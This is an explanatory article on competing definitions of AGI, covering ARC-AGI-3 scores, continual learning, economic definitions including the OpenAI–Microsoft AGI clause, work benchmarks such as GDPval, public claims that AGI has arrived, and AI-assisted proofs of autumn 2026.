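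Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports warnings that Astra's record depends on "heavy prompt optimization". That criticism doesn't fit well with the harness that ARC Prize describes, which preserves reasoning and summarises long histories but gives no hints about the games. With a harness that does give hints, designed at Duke University around a few public games, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

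The harness doesn't explain the whole rise either, because the model itself improved a great deal between July and September. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, though the two scores came from different harnesses. When both models used the same harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. Even with its memory preserved, GPT-5.6 Sol got only 38.3% on the public games, which are easier than the ones Astra nearly completed.

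Astra also learned quickly by the benchmark's standard. With its reasoning preserved, it used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected AI to still need more exploration than people even after it could finish the games, and says it was wrong. But Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

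Other companies have since caught up. By 22 November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. ARC Prize doesn't list the harness, but its figure for Astra comes from the run with OpenAI's settings, so these scores shouldn't be compared with the 62.7%. Success is still far from universal among language models. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

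### Why a full score doesn't prove AGI

ARC Prize would call a system an AGI if it could learn everything people can, just as efficiently. ARC-AGI-3 tests only a small part of that range. Unlike running a shop or raising a child, its games have fixed rules and a definite end, and the same action in the same situation always has the same result. Before anyone came close to a full score, ARC Prize had said that achieving one would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and after Astra's result it repeated that it wasn't claiming the model was AGI.

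The scoring also counts only the actions a system takes during the test, not the practice it had during training. A model may have played thousands of similar games, while a person taking the test has never seen one. Chollet's formula puts that practice in the denominator, as either priors or experience, so a model that needed it would score much lower. Outsiders can't make this correction because developers don't publish enough about their training data.

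There is some evidence that training on similar games may have helped Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes its results on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzles made by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 led Anthropic's Fable models by about 30% to 20% on ARC-AGI-3, but it matched Fable 5 on Witness. In one Witness game with common mechanics, it stated the hidden rules before making a move. In another, which combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Ning thinks these results are consistent with training on games of the same type, though his test can't show what Anthropic used. The private ARC-AGI-3 games are deliberately different from the public ones, which limits how much such training could help but doesn't rule out that it did.

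The format may also distort the comparison in the opposite direction, because people look at a picture while the model receives the grid as text. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, more than planning, decides how well systems do on ARC-AGI-3. The foundation disagrees, because the Duke harness let Opus 4.6 nearly complete a game using the ordinary text format. But that result shows only that perception wasn't an obstacle in one game, and a good harness may partly make up for poor perception.

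### Learning on the job

Many researchers think language models lack something that more training of the same kind won't supply. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a panel report on the future of the field. Of its 475 survey respondents, most of them academics, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The survey measured opinion, and it was done before the ARC-AGI-3 results. "Current approaches" is also vague, since it could mean only larger models trained on more text or could include models that reason at length and use tools.

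Continual learning is the missing ability that critics mention most. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, complained in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that you can't tell a model something and expect it to remember. A model's weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, normally stay fixed once customers are using it. During a conversation, the model can use whatever is in its context window, the text it can take into account at one time, which Karpathy compares to human working memory. When the conversation ends, the model retains nothing from it, whereas a new employee can learn from a mistake and do better the next day. Karpathy suggested that models lack an equivalent of sleep, when the human brain may work the day's experience into long-term memory.

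Developers can't simply keep adjusting a language model's weights after each conversation. Training a neural network on new material tends to damage what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Training on conversations can also make the model copy errors or malicious instructions from its users.

One reply is that learning within the context window may be enough. A model that reads a few examples of an unfamiliar task can often do it without any change to its weights. Astra did this impressively in its games, tracking objects, rules and unfinished plans over hundreds of moves in a compact notation it invented as it played. But each game was a separate test, so the results are little evidence of whether playing 49 games would make Astra better at the fiftieth, as Karpathy's employee gets better with experience.

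Developers can also store what a model learns in files outside it. Agno, a company that sells software for building agents, reports that the small model Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 37.33 on public ARC-AGI-3 games by itself and 96.42 with notes from GPT-5.6, while using only a third as much text per game. This is a vendor's own result on public games, and notes on a game that another model has already solved can give away the solution. The result does show that written notes can pass detailed lessons from one model to another, which would be useful in an office where similar jobs recur. It doesn't show that notes can build skills that people find hard to put into words, such as a doctor's ability to recognize which patient is seriously ill. Hendrycks and colleagues would count such files as a way around the missing memory, for which they gave GPT-5 no points.

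Companies can also retrain their models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was on ARC Prize's list in July 2026, GPT-6 in early September and GPT-6.2 in mid-November, so the company's newest weights are rarely more than a few months old. Retraining can teach a model new facts and better general habits, but the company chooses the training material, which usually won't include what one customer taught the model last week. Frequent retraining therefore only partly makes up for a model's inability to learn continually.

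The gap matters more for some jobs than for others. Models can now handle unfamiliar games if their reasoning is preserved for a few hours, and summaries and files may extend that to days. None of the results described here come from a model working in one place for months, with thousands of small corrections to remember.

### Learning from little data

A child hears fewer than 100 million words by about the age of 13. Meta trained its 2024 model Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), over 100,000 times as much language. Joscha Bach relies on comparisons like this when he complains that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need the whole internet, as does LeCun when he remarks that a teenager learns to drive in 20 hours.

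Karpathy also criticises how models learn from trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat the steps from attempts that ended in a correct answer. Those attempts may include several wrong turns, which the basic method also reinforces, whereas a student would look back and work out which steps had helped. The model learns only whether the answer was right from perhaps hundreds of lines of work, so it needs an enormous number of attempts.

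Defenders of language models reply that a child doesn't start from nothing. Evolution shaped the human brain over hundreds of millions of years, and training on the internet may be a crude substitute for that process, as Karpathy himself has suggested. They think the fair comparison is between an adult and a trained model, each facing something new. In that comparison, Astra needed fewer moves than the typical successful human player. This reply is weaker under Chollet's formula, which counts a system's priors against it wherever they came from. But people who want to know what a finished system can do at work may not care how much text it was trained on, as long as someone else has already paid for the training.

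The reply is weakest for new tasks that aren't much like anything in the training data. The foundation wrote in March 2026 that reasoning models could automate a field only if they had enough knowledge of it and an exact way to check their answers, such as running a program, whereas human reasoning isn't tied to knowledge of a field in this way. Astra's later success with games it had no description of counts against the strong form of the claim about models. However, those games give an exact signal when a level is complete, which many human jobs never do.

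### Models of the physical world

Yann LeCun disputes the idea that children learn from far less data than language models. In his talks, he has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received about 2 million bytes a second through the optic nerves. That comes to roughly 10^14 bytes, about as much data as the text used to train a large language model. If he is right, children learn from a richer source rather than from less data, since text leaves out most of what people know about how objects fall, bend and block each other.

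LeCun therefore wants systems to learn a world model, which predicts what will happen if the system takes a particular action. He thinks such models should predict in abstract terms, for example that a glass will fall, rather than predict every pixel of the scene. A system could then compare several plans before acting. Meta's V-JEPA 2, released in 2025 while LeCun was its chief AI scientist, learned from more than a million hours of video and then from about 62 hours of robot recordings. It could plan simple movements for a robot arm in laboratories it had not seen. This supports his method, although moving objects around a table requires far less than general intelligence.

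Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, raised a different objection when he spoke to Patel in September 2025. He said that a language model learns what a person would say, not what will happen. He argued that because it has no goal in the world, it has no basis for judging one answer better than another. He wants AI to learn continually from its own experience, as an animal does when it acts, sees the result and adjusts.

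Sutton's description fits the first stage of training, on text, better than the later stages, in which models get rewards for correct answers and working programs. It also doesn't fit what ARC Prize saw when it gave Astra a place to run its own code. In a maze game with moving guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and patrols. It also wrote a tool that checked its predictions against what happened in the game. This amounts to a small world model in LeCun's sense, and Astra corrected it by experience, much as Sutton asks. But Astra kept what it learned in code and notes, and its weights stayed the same.

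Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks generalise badly beyond their training data and need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules. He could reasonably cite Astra's programs and invented algebra as support, and he has already said that models using code interpreters vindicate him. Supporters of scaling can answer that the model wrote the rules itself, rather than having them built in by hand. Both sides can accept what Astra did but disagree about whether such a system still counts as a language model.

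Astra's maze has perfectly regular rules and waits for the player to move, so a short program can describe it completely, which isn't possible for a kitchen or a busy road. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished the video game *Pokémon FireRed* using only images of the screen. This is closer to ordinary seeing, but the game, like the maze, lets the player stop and think. None of these results tests whether a language model could learn to drive in 20 hours.

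## Definitions by work and economic effect

Some economic definitions of AGI are based on how much paid work a system can do, and others on how much the economy changes once people use it. How the system learned what it knows doesn't matter in either case. The best-known economic definition is in OpenAI's charter, and the company's largest partnership depended on it for almost seven years.

### OpenAI's charter, phrase by phrase

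OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", without explaining any of these terms. Yet OpenAI based a serious promise on this definition, saying it will stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. The promise would typically apply when the project has a better-than-even chance of success within two years, which is hard to estimate without knowing what counts as success.

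"Highly autonomous" rules out a tool that only helps a person work faster. A lawyer who drafts twice as many contracts with a chatbot is still doing the work. But OpenAI set no limit on how much people may supervise the system, and most human employees also have a manager who assigns jobs and checks the results. *The OpenAI Mission*, written in 2019 by two of the company's founders, Brockman and Sutskever, uses "automated systems" instead. That is a weaker condition, since payroll software is automated but hardly autonomous.

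The plural "systems" might allow a large collection of specialised programs to qualify, even if none of them is general. AGI Society faced a similar problem when it assessed GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had just announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, but an internal model other than Astra had produced it. Several systems together may be able to do things that none of them can do alone.

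"Outperform humans" does not specify which humans, or whether a lower price counts as outperforming them. A translation program that is slightly worse than a professional translator but costs a thousandth as much could take most of the market.

"Most" could refer to jobs, hours or wages. In a town with 60 cleaners who earn $20,000 each and 40 programmers who earn $100,000 each, a system that outperforms every programmer and no cleaner covers 40% of the jobs but 77% of the wages. The machines' share of valuable work can also shrink over time even if they perform as well as before, because when machines do a kind of work cheaply, its price falls and people move into other work.

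"Economically valuable" presumably means paid, which would exclude a parent's childcare but include a nanny's. Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* adds that the economic value of many jobs is hard to define.

OpenAI also didn't say whether physical work counts, and this may matter more than anything else in the definition. If it does, AGI requires robots that can lay bricks and wash patients. Otherwise, software alone could qualify.

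In 2005 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson suggested replacing Alan Turing's conversation test with an employment test, in which machines have to do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. Progress is measured as the percentage of those jobs that machines can do acceptably, meaning well enough to keep the job. Nilsson saw that engineers might pass the test with a separate program for each occupation, so he urged them to build one system that could be taught any job, as a person can. Nobody has turned his proposal into a standard test, which would require trying machines in thousands of occupations.

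### The clause in Microsoft's contract

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, putting in $1 billion and getting the right to sell only OpenAI's pre-AGI technology. Their contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed*, the contract used the definition from OpenAI's charter, but in the singular, "a highly autonomous system".

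OpenAI and Microsoft later added a financial condition to their definition of AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a December 2024 report by the news site The Information about a 2023 agreement between them. Under that agreement, OpenAI would count as having achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. At the time, OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*.

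Profit is a poor sign of intelligence, as Hendrycks and colleagues' iPhone example shows. A company with a highly capable model could also miss the threshold because competitors had forced prices down. The threshold may not have been fixed, either. California Insider reports trial evidence that Microsoft's own target return was $92 billion, rising by 20% a year from 2025 on top of inflation. If the AGI threshold followed that target, it would have more than doubled in four years without any change in the technology.

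In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if AGI arrived (Microsoft, 2025). But the panel's confirmation would end OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft, which Reuters put at about 20% of OpenAI's revenue. This gave OpenAI a strong financial reason to declare AGI and Microsoft one to dispute it. The Decoder noted that the companies hadn't said who would sit on the panel or what criteria it would use.

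Reuters compared the arrangement to catastrophe bonds, which make investors pay for damage from storms and earthquakes. Vague terms in early bonds led to disputes, including a five-year legal fight over a 2008 hurricane. Issuers have since moved towards triggers that anyone can check, such as the wind speed at a particular place, but AGI has no comparable measure.

The companies dropped the clause on 27 April 2026. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI would make its payments through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft gave up its exclusive licence. "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty", a person familiar with its position told the Financial Times, whose report The Irish Times carried as *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026). The companies also dropped the expert panel, according to Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram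 contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026). Under these terms, Brockman's remark in September that "we're there" did not change what OpenAI owed Microsoft.

AGI may have appeared in at least one other contract. Reuters cites a report that part of Amazon's investment in OpenAI could depend on OpenAI going public or achieving AGI. GeekWire found that the filings list a milestone, besides a stock market listing, that would oblige Amazon to pay, but the milestone's definition is blacked out. OpenAI now uses the term more loosely. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published the day before the Microsoft clause ended, repeats the company's mission to make AGI benefit humanity but doesn't define AGI.

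### Grading single tasks

Researchers have tried to measure directly how much paid work AI can do. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of office work, covers 44 occupations. These are the highest-earning occupations done mainly on a computer in each of the nine sectors that contribute more than 5% of US output. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied 1,320 tasks based on their own work. Each task consists of a request, usually with files to consult, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet or a slide deck. An expert needs about seven hours on average to complete a task.

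For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the model's product with the professional's, without being told which was which. They spent over an hour on each comparison. In the published results, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its products rated as good as the professional's or better. OpenAI reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

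These percentages include ties, so a model that tied every comparison would score 100% without outperforming anyone. The grading is also partly a matter of taste, and two experts agreed only 71% of the time. Presentation affected the results too, and a prompt telling GPT-5 to check its work and page layouts raised its win rate by 5 percentage points. The graders may sometimes have guessed which work was a model's, since Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

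Even a model with a perfect score would not meet the charter's definition. Workers in the 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year, while all American wages total roughly $10 trillion. The tasks are also easier than the jobs they come from, because each request contains all the background a worker would normally have to find. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when given less context. They also left out work that requires talking to other people or using a company's own software.

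### Grading whole projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) sets a harder test. Researchers from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI collected 240 complete projects, including video games, product designs, architectural plans and data analysis. Most came from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork. The average project took a person 28.9 hours and cost $633, though half cost $200 or less.

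An AI agent gets the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the AI's work is acceptable and at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025 the best agent's rate was 2.5%, or about six projects. The evaluators agreed with each other more than 94% of the time, but high agreement is easier to reach when nearly all the work fails.

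Mazeika and colleagues also measure how much money the AI would save:

autoflation = 1 − (cost of all projects using the cheapest successful method ÷ cost of all projects done by people)

Suppose freelancers charge $200 for one project and $600 for another. If an AI completes the first for $5 and fails the second, the total cost falls from $800 to $605, so autoflation is 24%. The automation rate would be 50%, because it gives both projects the same weight.

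The 2.5% result predates every model released in 2026, so it doesn't measure what GPT-6 Astra can do. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam and 41.4% on AutomationBench, two newer benchmarks listed by AGI Society. These scores are self-reported and cover different tasks, so comparing them with the 2.5% would not show how fast AI has improved at freelance work.

### Why projects are harder than tasks

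In October 2025 the best AI matched or beat professionals on nearly half of single tasks but completed one freelance project in forty. Part of the reason is that errors accumulate. If a project has n steps, the system gets each one right with probability p, and any uncorrected mistake ruins the result, then:

chance of completing the project = pⁿ

If a system completes each step of a 20-step project with 95% reliability, its chance of completing them all is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. At 99% reliability, the chance is 82%. A small improvement on each step can therefore greatly increase the number of projects finished. The actual chance is higher than this formula gives if the system notices and repairs its mistakes, and lower if one misunderstanding of the brief spoils every later step.

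The average freelance project takes about as long as four GDPval tasks. Four successes in a row at 47.6% each would happen about 5% of the time, not far from the 2.5% that Mazeika and colleagues found. The similarity is probably partly a coincidence, because the two tests differ in more than length. GDPval's graders choose between two products, so a flawed one can win if the professional's is worse, while a freelance client needs something usable. The freelance projects also involve much more design, audio and video, whereas Mazeika and colleagues think GDPval mostly tests skills that many professions share, such as writing and searching the web.

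The freelance test also sets an unusually high standard for people, because it includes only projects that a freelancer completed successfully. Another freelancer given the same brief would sometimes fail, so the human score would be below 100%. Neither test includes a client who changes the request halfway through, which is common in real jobs.

### Transformative AI

In 2016, Holden Karnofsky, who then ran the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, proposed defining transformative AI as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because the definition depends on effect, a system with every human ability would not qualify if its owners never used it. Human-like breadth isn't required either, so a system that could only do science might qualify if its inventions changed the world enough.

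Karnofsky used the term "transformative AI" to pick out the kind of AI his foundation should worry about, and he gave it at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years. That is a real prediction, because such AI might not arrive. But if someone defines AGI as AI that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did, their prediction that AGI will change society that much is true by definition. If a machine could do everything an educated adult can and the economy carried on as before, the forecaster could simply say that it wasn't AGI.

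A forecast of a system's economic effect can turn out to be wrong only if it describes the system without mentioning that effect. One such forecast is that a system scoring 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' ten abilities will change the economy as much as steam power did. The charter's definition is less clear-cut because it describes an ability, but one chosen for its economic importance.

Karnofsky also gave a more concrete version, which counts AI as transformative if it can do the tasks that made up most full-time jobs in 2016, without help and at about the cost of hiring people. Fixing the year keeps the set of jobs from changing as people move into new work. This version specifies only a system's abilities and cost. Calling such a system "transformative" assumes that it would bring about a new industrial revolution, which is an open question.

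According to Reuters, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, dismissed claims of having reached AGI as benchmark hacking and said the real benchmark would be the world economy growing by 10%. Growth is easy to check, but only after the change has happened, so governments and workers would get no warning from this test.

### Price, law and adoption

Definitions based on work are attractive because they concern what most people want to know about AI, such as whether it will take their job. They are also harder to satisfy with a clever demonstration, since a client won't pay for a broken video game however well the model that made it does on puzzles.

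But the economic result can change while the system stays the same. GPT-6 Astra cost far more per game than a human tester on ARC-AGI-3, but if the price of computing fell by 99%, it would become the cheaper player without getting any better. Laws can also change the result. A program might read X-rays more accurately than any doctor, but if the law requires a doctor to sign every report, the hospital still has to employ one. Adoption also takes time. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that electricity and computers took years or decades to spread through the economy, and they built GDPval partly because statistics on the use of AI lag behind what it can do.

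Testing ability directly avoids much of this delay, but loses some of the economic definition's appeal. GDPval can show that a model writes a better report than an accountant, but not whether anyone will use the model for this work, or whether the accountant will lose her job or take on more clients. Those questions require data on costs and employment as well as test scores.

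## Claims that AGI has already been reached

People have claimed since at least 2023 that AGI already exists. Most did not apply any of the tests described so far, so readers have to infer their definition of AGI from their arguments.

### What the claims assume

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig based their 2023 essay on language models' ability to do things nobody had directly trained them to do. "We got AGI when we started to have language," Agüera y Arcas told Musser. He sees no clean separation between language and reasoning in these models. His implied definition covers any system that people can ask for almost anything, even if it often answers badly, so the chatbots of 2023 count as much as GPT-6 Astra does.

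Chen, Belkin and colleagues set a higher standard in a 2026 *Nature* comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They conclude that generally intelligent machines exist "by reasonable standards" (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). As Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, explains, they weigh three tiers of evidence instead of looking for one decisive test. The first tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second includes gold-medal olympiad results, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs. Chen and colleagues think the best language models have passed the first two tiers, and they don't require the third because few people could pass it either.

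This resembles how people judge one another, since nobody demands a great discovery from a colleague before calling her intelligent. But people can assume that an olympiad medallist will remember a conversation the next day, and GPT-5's score of zero for storing memories shows that they can't assume the same of models. *Turing cycles* (2026), an essay written in reply, also objects that the comment switches from "general intelligence" to "AGI". A system could have some general intelligence, as a small child does, and still fall far short of what most definitions of AGI require.

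Jensen Huang has made the claim twice, on different grounds. In March 2026, Lex Fridman suggested to him on a podcast that an AI able to run a technology company worth over a billion dollars would count as AGI. "I think we've achieved AGI," Huang replied, according to Geo.tv (2026). He gave the hypothetical example of an agent creating an app that millions of people use for a short time, so the company would not have to last to meet this definition. He then put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent". Google DeepMind had published its ten-faculty framework days earlier, according to Fortune (2026).

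On 6 September Huang wrote that "AGI has arrived", this time because of Astra, which OpenAI had trained on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). The number of chips gives some idea of the training cost, but little idea of what the model can do. TechSpot (2026) remarks that Huang sounded both times as if he was trying to sell more chips, and that Astra trails Anthropic's Claude in some areas. His commercial interest doesn't make him wrong, but he gave no definition of AGI that would let anyone check his claim.

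Greg Brockman made a more hedged claim in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*. He said "we're into the AGI era now" but left open whether it began with Astra, the model before it or the one after. He expected OpenAI to "cross most people's AGI threshold" with one of those three models. He called the concept "blurry" and said OpenAI had once expected a single moment that everyone would recognise.

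Brockman came closest to defining AGI when he described a system that can learn from its user and adapt to the user's needs. He considers it a detail whether the system does this by changing its weights or by writing notes to itself, and he is struck by how much the models have achieved with notes. If he is right, the lack of continual learning is a much smaller obstacle to AGI, though the evidence that notes work so far comes from games and short projects.

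### The replies

The AGI Society compared Astra with tests that researchers have proposed over the decades and concluded that none of them is generally accepted. They include Turing's conversation test; the Lovelace Test, in which a machine has to create something its designers can't explain; and Steve Wozniak's coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. For the first two, the society had evidence only from earlier GPT models. Astra can't attempt the third because it has no body.

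Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that a high benchmark score shows only that a system is good at that benchmark. She doesn't accept that Astra is AGI, because no definition of AGI is stable enough to judge it by. By the same reasoning, nobody can show that Astra isn't AGI.

Shane Legg applied OpenAI's own definition, which is about economically valuable work, so his objection is easier to assess than Huang's claim. He told the Financial Times that Astra does some impressive things but in his view doesn't meet that standard, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). Still, he offered a judgement rather than a measurement, and he works for one of OpenAI's competitors.

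Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours, complaining of "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*. He pointed to ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had chosen for a bet about AI at the end of 2027. They agreed that success at eight or more would be strong evidence of generality. Some of the tasks are ordinary, such as following the plot of a new film or learning a new video game within hours. Others are professional, such as writing a legal brief without inventing cases. Three require work good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, an Oscar or a Nobel Prize, and a system can't reach eight without doing at least one of these. Hardly any human could pass, and Forrester objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence rather than AGI.

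Ben Goertzel, who has used Astra, told Musser that it helps him get more done but lacks a creative spark. He also complained that it does nothing he couldn't do himself. That doesn't rule out AGI, because a system that could do everything Goertzel can do would satisfy most definitions of the term. But he was speaking only of the work he had given Astra.

### Current systems under each definition

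The table sets each definition against the evidence for the strongest systems.

| Definition | Met? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended language ability (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Yes, since 2023 | Chatbots can attempt almost any request |
| First two tiers of evidence (Chen and colleagues) | Yes, in their own judgement | Olympiad results, PhD-level problems |
| Ten abilities of an educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No measurement for 2026 models | GPT-5 scored 57% in 2025 |
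| Ten faculties compared with a sample of adults (Burnell and colleagues) | No measurement | The framework came without results for real systems |
| "Competent" at most cognitive tasks (Morris and colleagues) | No measurement | Nobody has settled the list of tasks |
| Minimal AGI (Legg) | No measurement | Legg thinks it is still to come |
| Full range of the human brain (Hassabis) | No measurement | Hassabis thinks it is still to come |
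| Everything an average person can do on a computer | Partly measured | OpenAI reports 72.6% for Astra on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use |
| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | Exact measurement impossible | None |
| Learning everything people can, as efficiently (Chollet and ARC Prize) | Measured only for puzzles and small games | Near-perfect scores, which ignore practice during training |
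| Most economically valuable work (OpenAI's charter) | No direct measurement | GPT-5.4 matched or beat experts on 83% of office tasks; the best agent of 2025 completed 2.5% of freelance projects |
| Jobs that people do for pay (Nilsson) | No measurement | Nobody has run the test |
| About $100 billion in profits (OpenAI and Microsoft, 2023) | No | In 2024 OpenAI expected no annual profit before 2029 |
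| Change as large as the Industrial Revolution (Karnofsky) | No | The economy has not changed on that scale |

Current systems clearly meet two of the standards, both proposed by people arguing that AGI had arrived. The two they clearly fail depend on money or social change. Nobody has measured whether they meet most of the others, so a confident "no" needs defending as much as a confident "yes". The indirect evidence favours "no" for any definition that includes learning on the job, which language models are still weak at.

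### The Einstein test

Demis Hassabis has proposed a test for the creative part of his definition. Developers would train a system only on what people knew by 1901 and see whether it could come up with special relativity, as Einstein did in 1905. 虎嗅网's *Google DeepMind CEO测试AI创造力* (2026) discusses this version. In the version quoted in The News International's *New AGI benchmark* (2026), the cutoff is 1911 and the goal is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, describes the same version and dates Einstein's result to 1915.

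The physics of 1901 contained a contradiction. In Newton's mechanics speeds add up, so light from a moving lamp should travel faster, but in Maxwell's equations light has a fixed speed. Most physicists tried to resolve this within the old framework. Einstein instead gave up the assumption that time passes at the same rate for everyone.

The article on 虎嗅网 predicts that a language model would fail at this step. It could identify the contradiction and list many possible repairs, but it would judge them by the physics it had learned, which assumed absolute time. Tom Zahavy makes a related argument about general relativity in *LLMs can't jump* (2026). He thinks a model could plausibly deduce the consequences of Einstein's assumptions, but that there were too few observations for anyone to find the assumptions themselves as a pattern in data. Both arguments rest on a view of how language models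 work rather than on results from running the test.

No current commercial model can take the test, because all of them were trained on text about Einstein. The test would require a new model trained only on old texts, an approach researchers have begun to explore, according to Spektrum's *Grenzen des maschinellen Entdeckens*. Far less text survives from before 1901 than today's models train on, so a model might fail because it had too little training data. A success could also be misleading if a later edition slipped into the training data or a tester who knew the answer asked leading questions about clocks and light.

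According to *Το Τεστ του Αϊνστάιν στην Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, Elon Musk has objected that the Einstein test defines superintelligence rather than AGI, because Einstein was so exceptional. He has a point about machines that fail the test, since nearly every physicist alive in 1905 also failed to discover relativity. A machine that did no better could still be as intelligent as a person.

### The mathematical results of autumn 2026

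Recent mathematics shows what AI can contribute to original research. The first result concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians want to know whether a smooth flow can break down, for instance by reaching infinite speed in a finite time. In September, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working in a personal capacity, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University published papers showing that some equations for fluids can fail in this way if a smooth external force acts on the fluid. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that OpenAI announced the same day that its agents had resolved a version of the Navier–Stokes problem with such a force.

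OpenAI says that an unreleased model more capable than Astra produced its proof, and that Astra then put the proof into a form that a computer can check and verified it. On 10 September the AGI Society still described the proof as subject to independent scrutiny. A dispute over credit makes it harder to judge how much humans contributed. Buckmaster alleged that an OpenAI researcher had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because of his employer. The researcher called the allegation "false and inflammatory".

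Outsiders have checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis much more thoroughly. Alpöge released it on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can verify each step of an argument. Lean doesn't check whether the theorem in a file is the famous problem or an easier one with the same name, so the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) used two independent tools to compare Alpöge's theorem with the standard statement of the hypothesis, and found that they match. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several separately written programs accepted the proof. Two of these programs come with formal proofs that they can't accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

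Sutherland (2026) checked the proof for hidden assumptions, which could still have made it worthless, and found in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. Inc. Russia reports that he had finished his checks by 27 November. The unwire.hk article *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) explains that the proof also covers a generalised hypothesis about a family called Dirichlet L-functions, but not the still broader conjectures.

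These checks leave little doubt that the theorem is true, but mathematicians don't yet understand why. The Fields medallist James Maynard noted that no human fully understands the proof and found it "slightly unsatisfying" that it came from AI, according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). In early December, the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its $1 million prize for a solution. Its rules require publication, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*.

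Alpöge and Claude both made substantial contributions. Alpöge started from the work of Sergei Stepanov, who proved a comparable result in an easier area of mathematics in 1969. Stepanov used a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers, and Alpöge says he found a substitute, a chain of mathematical transformations. Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge credits it with the crucial steps, the Hindustan Times reports. This description of who did what comes from Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude.

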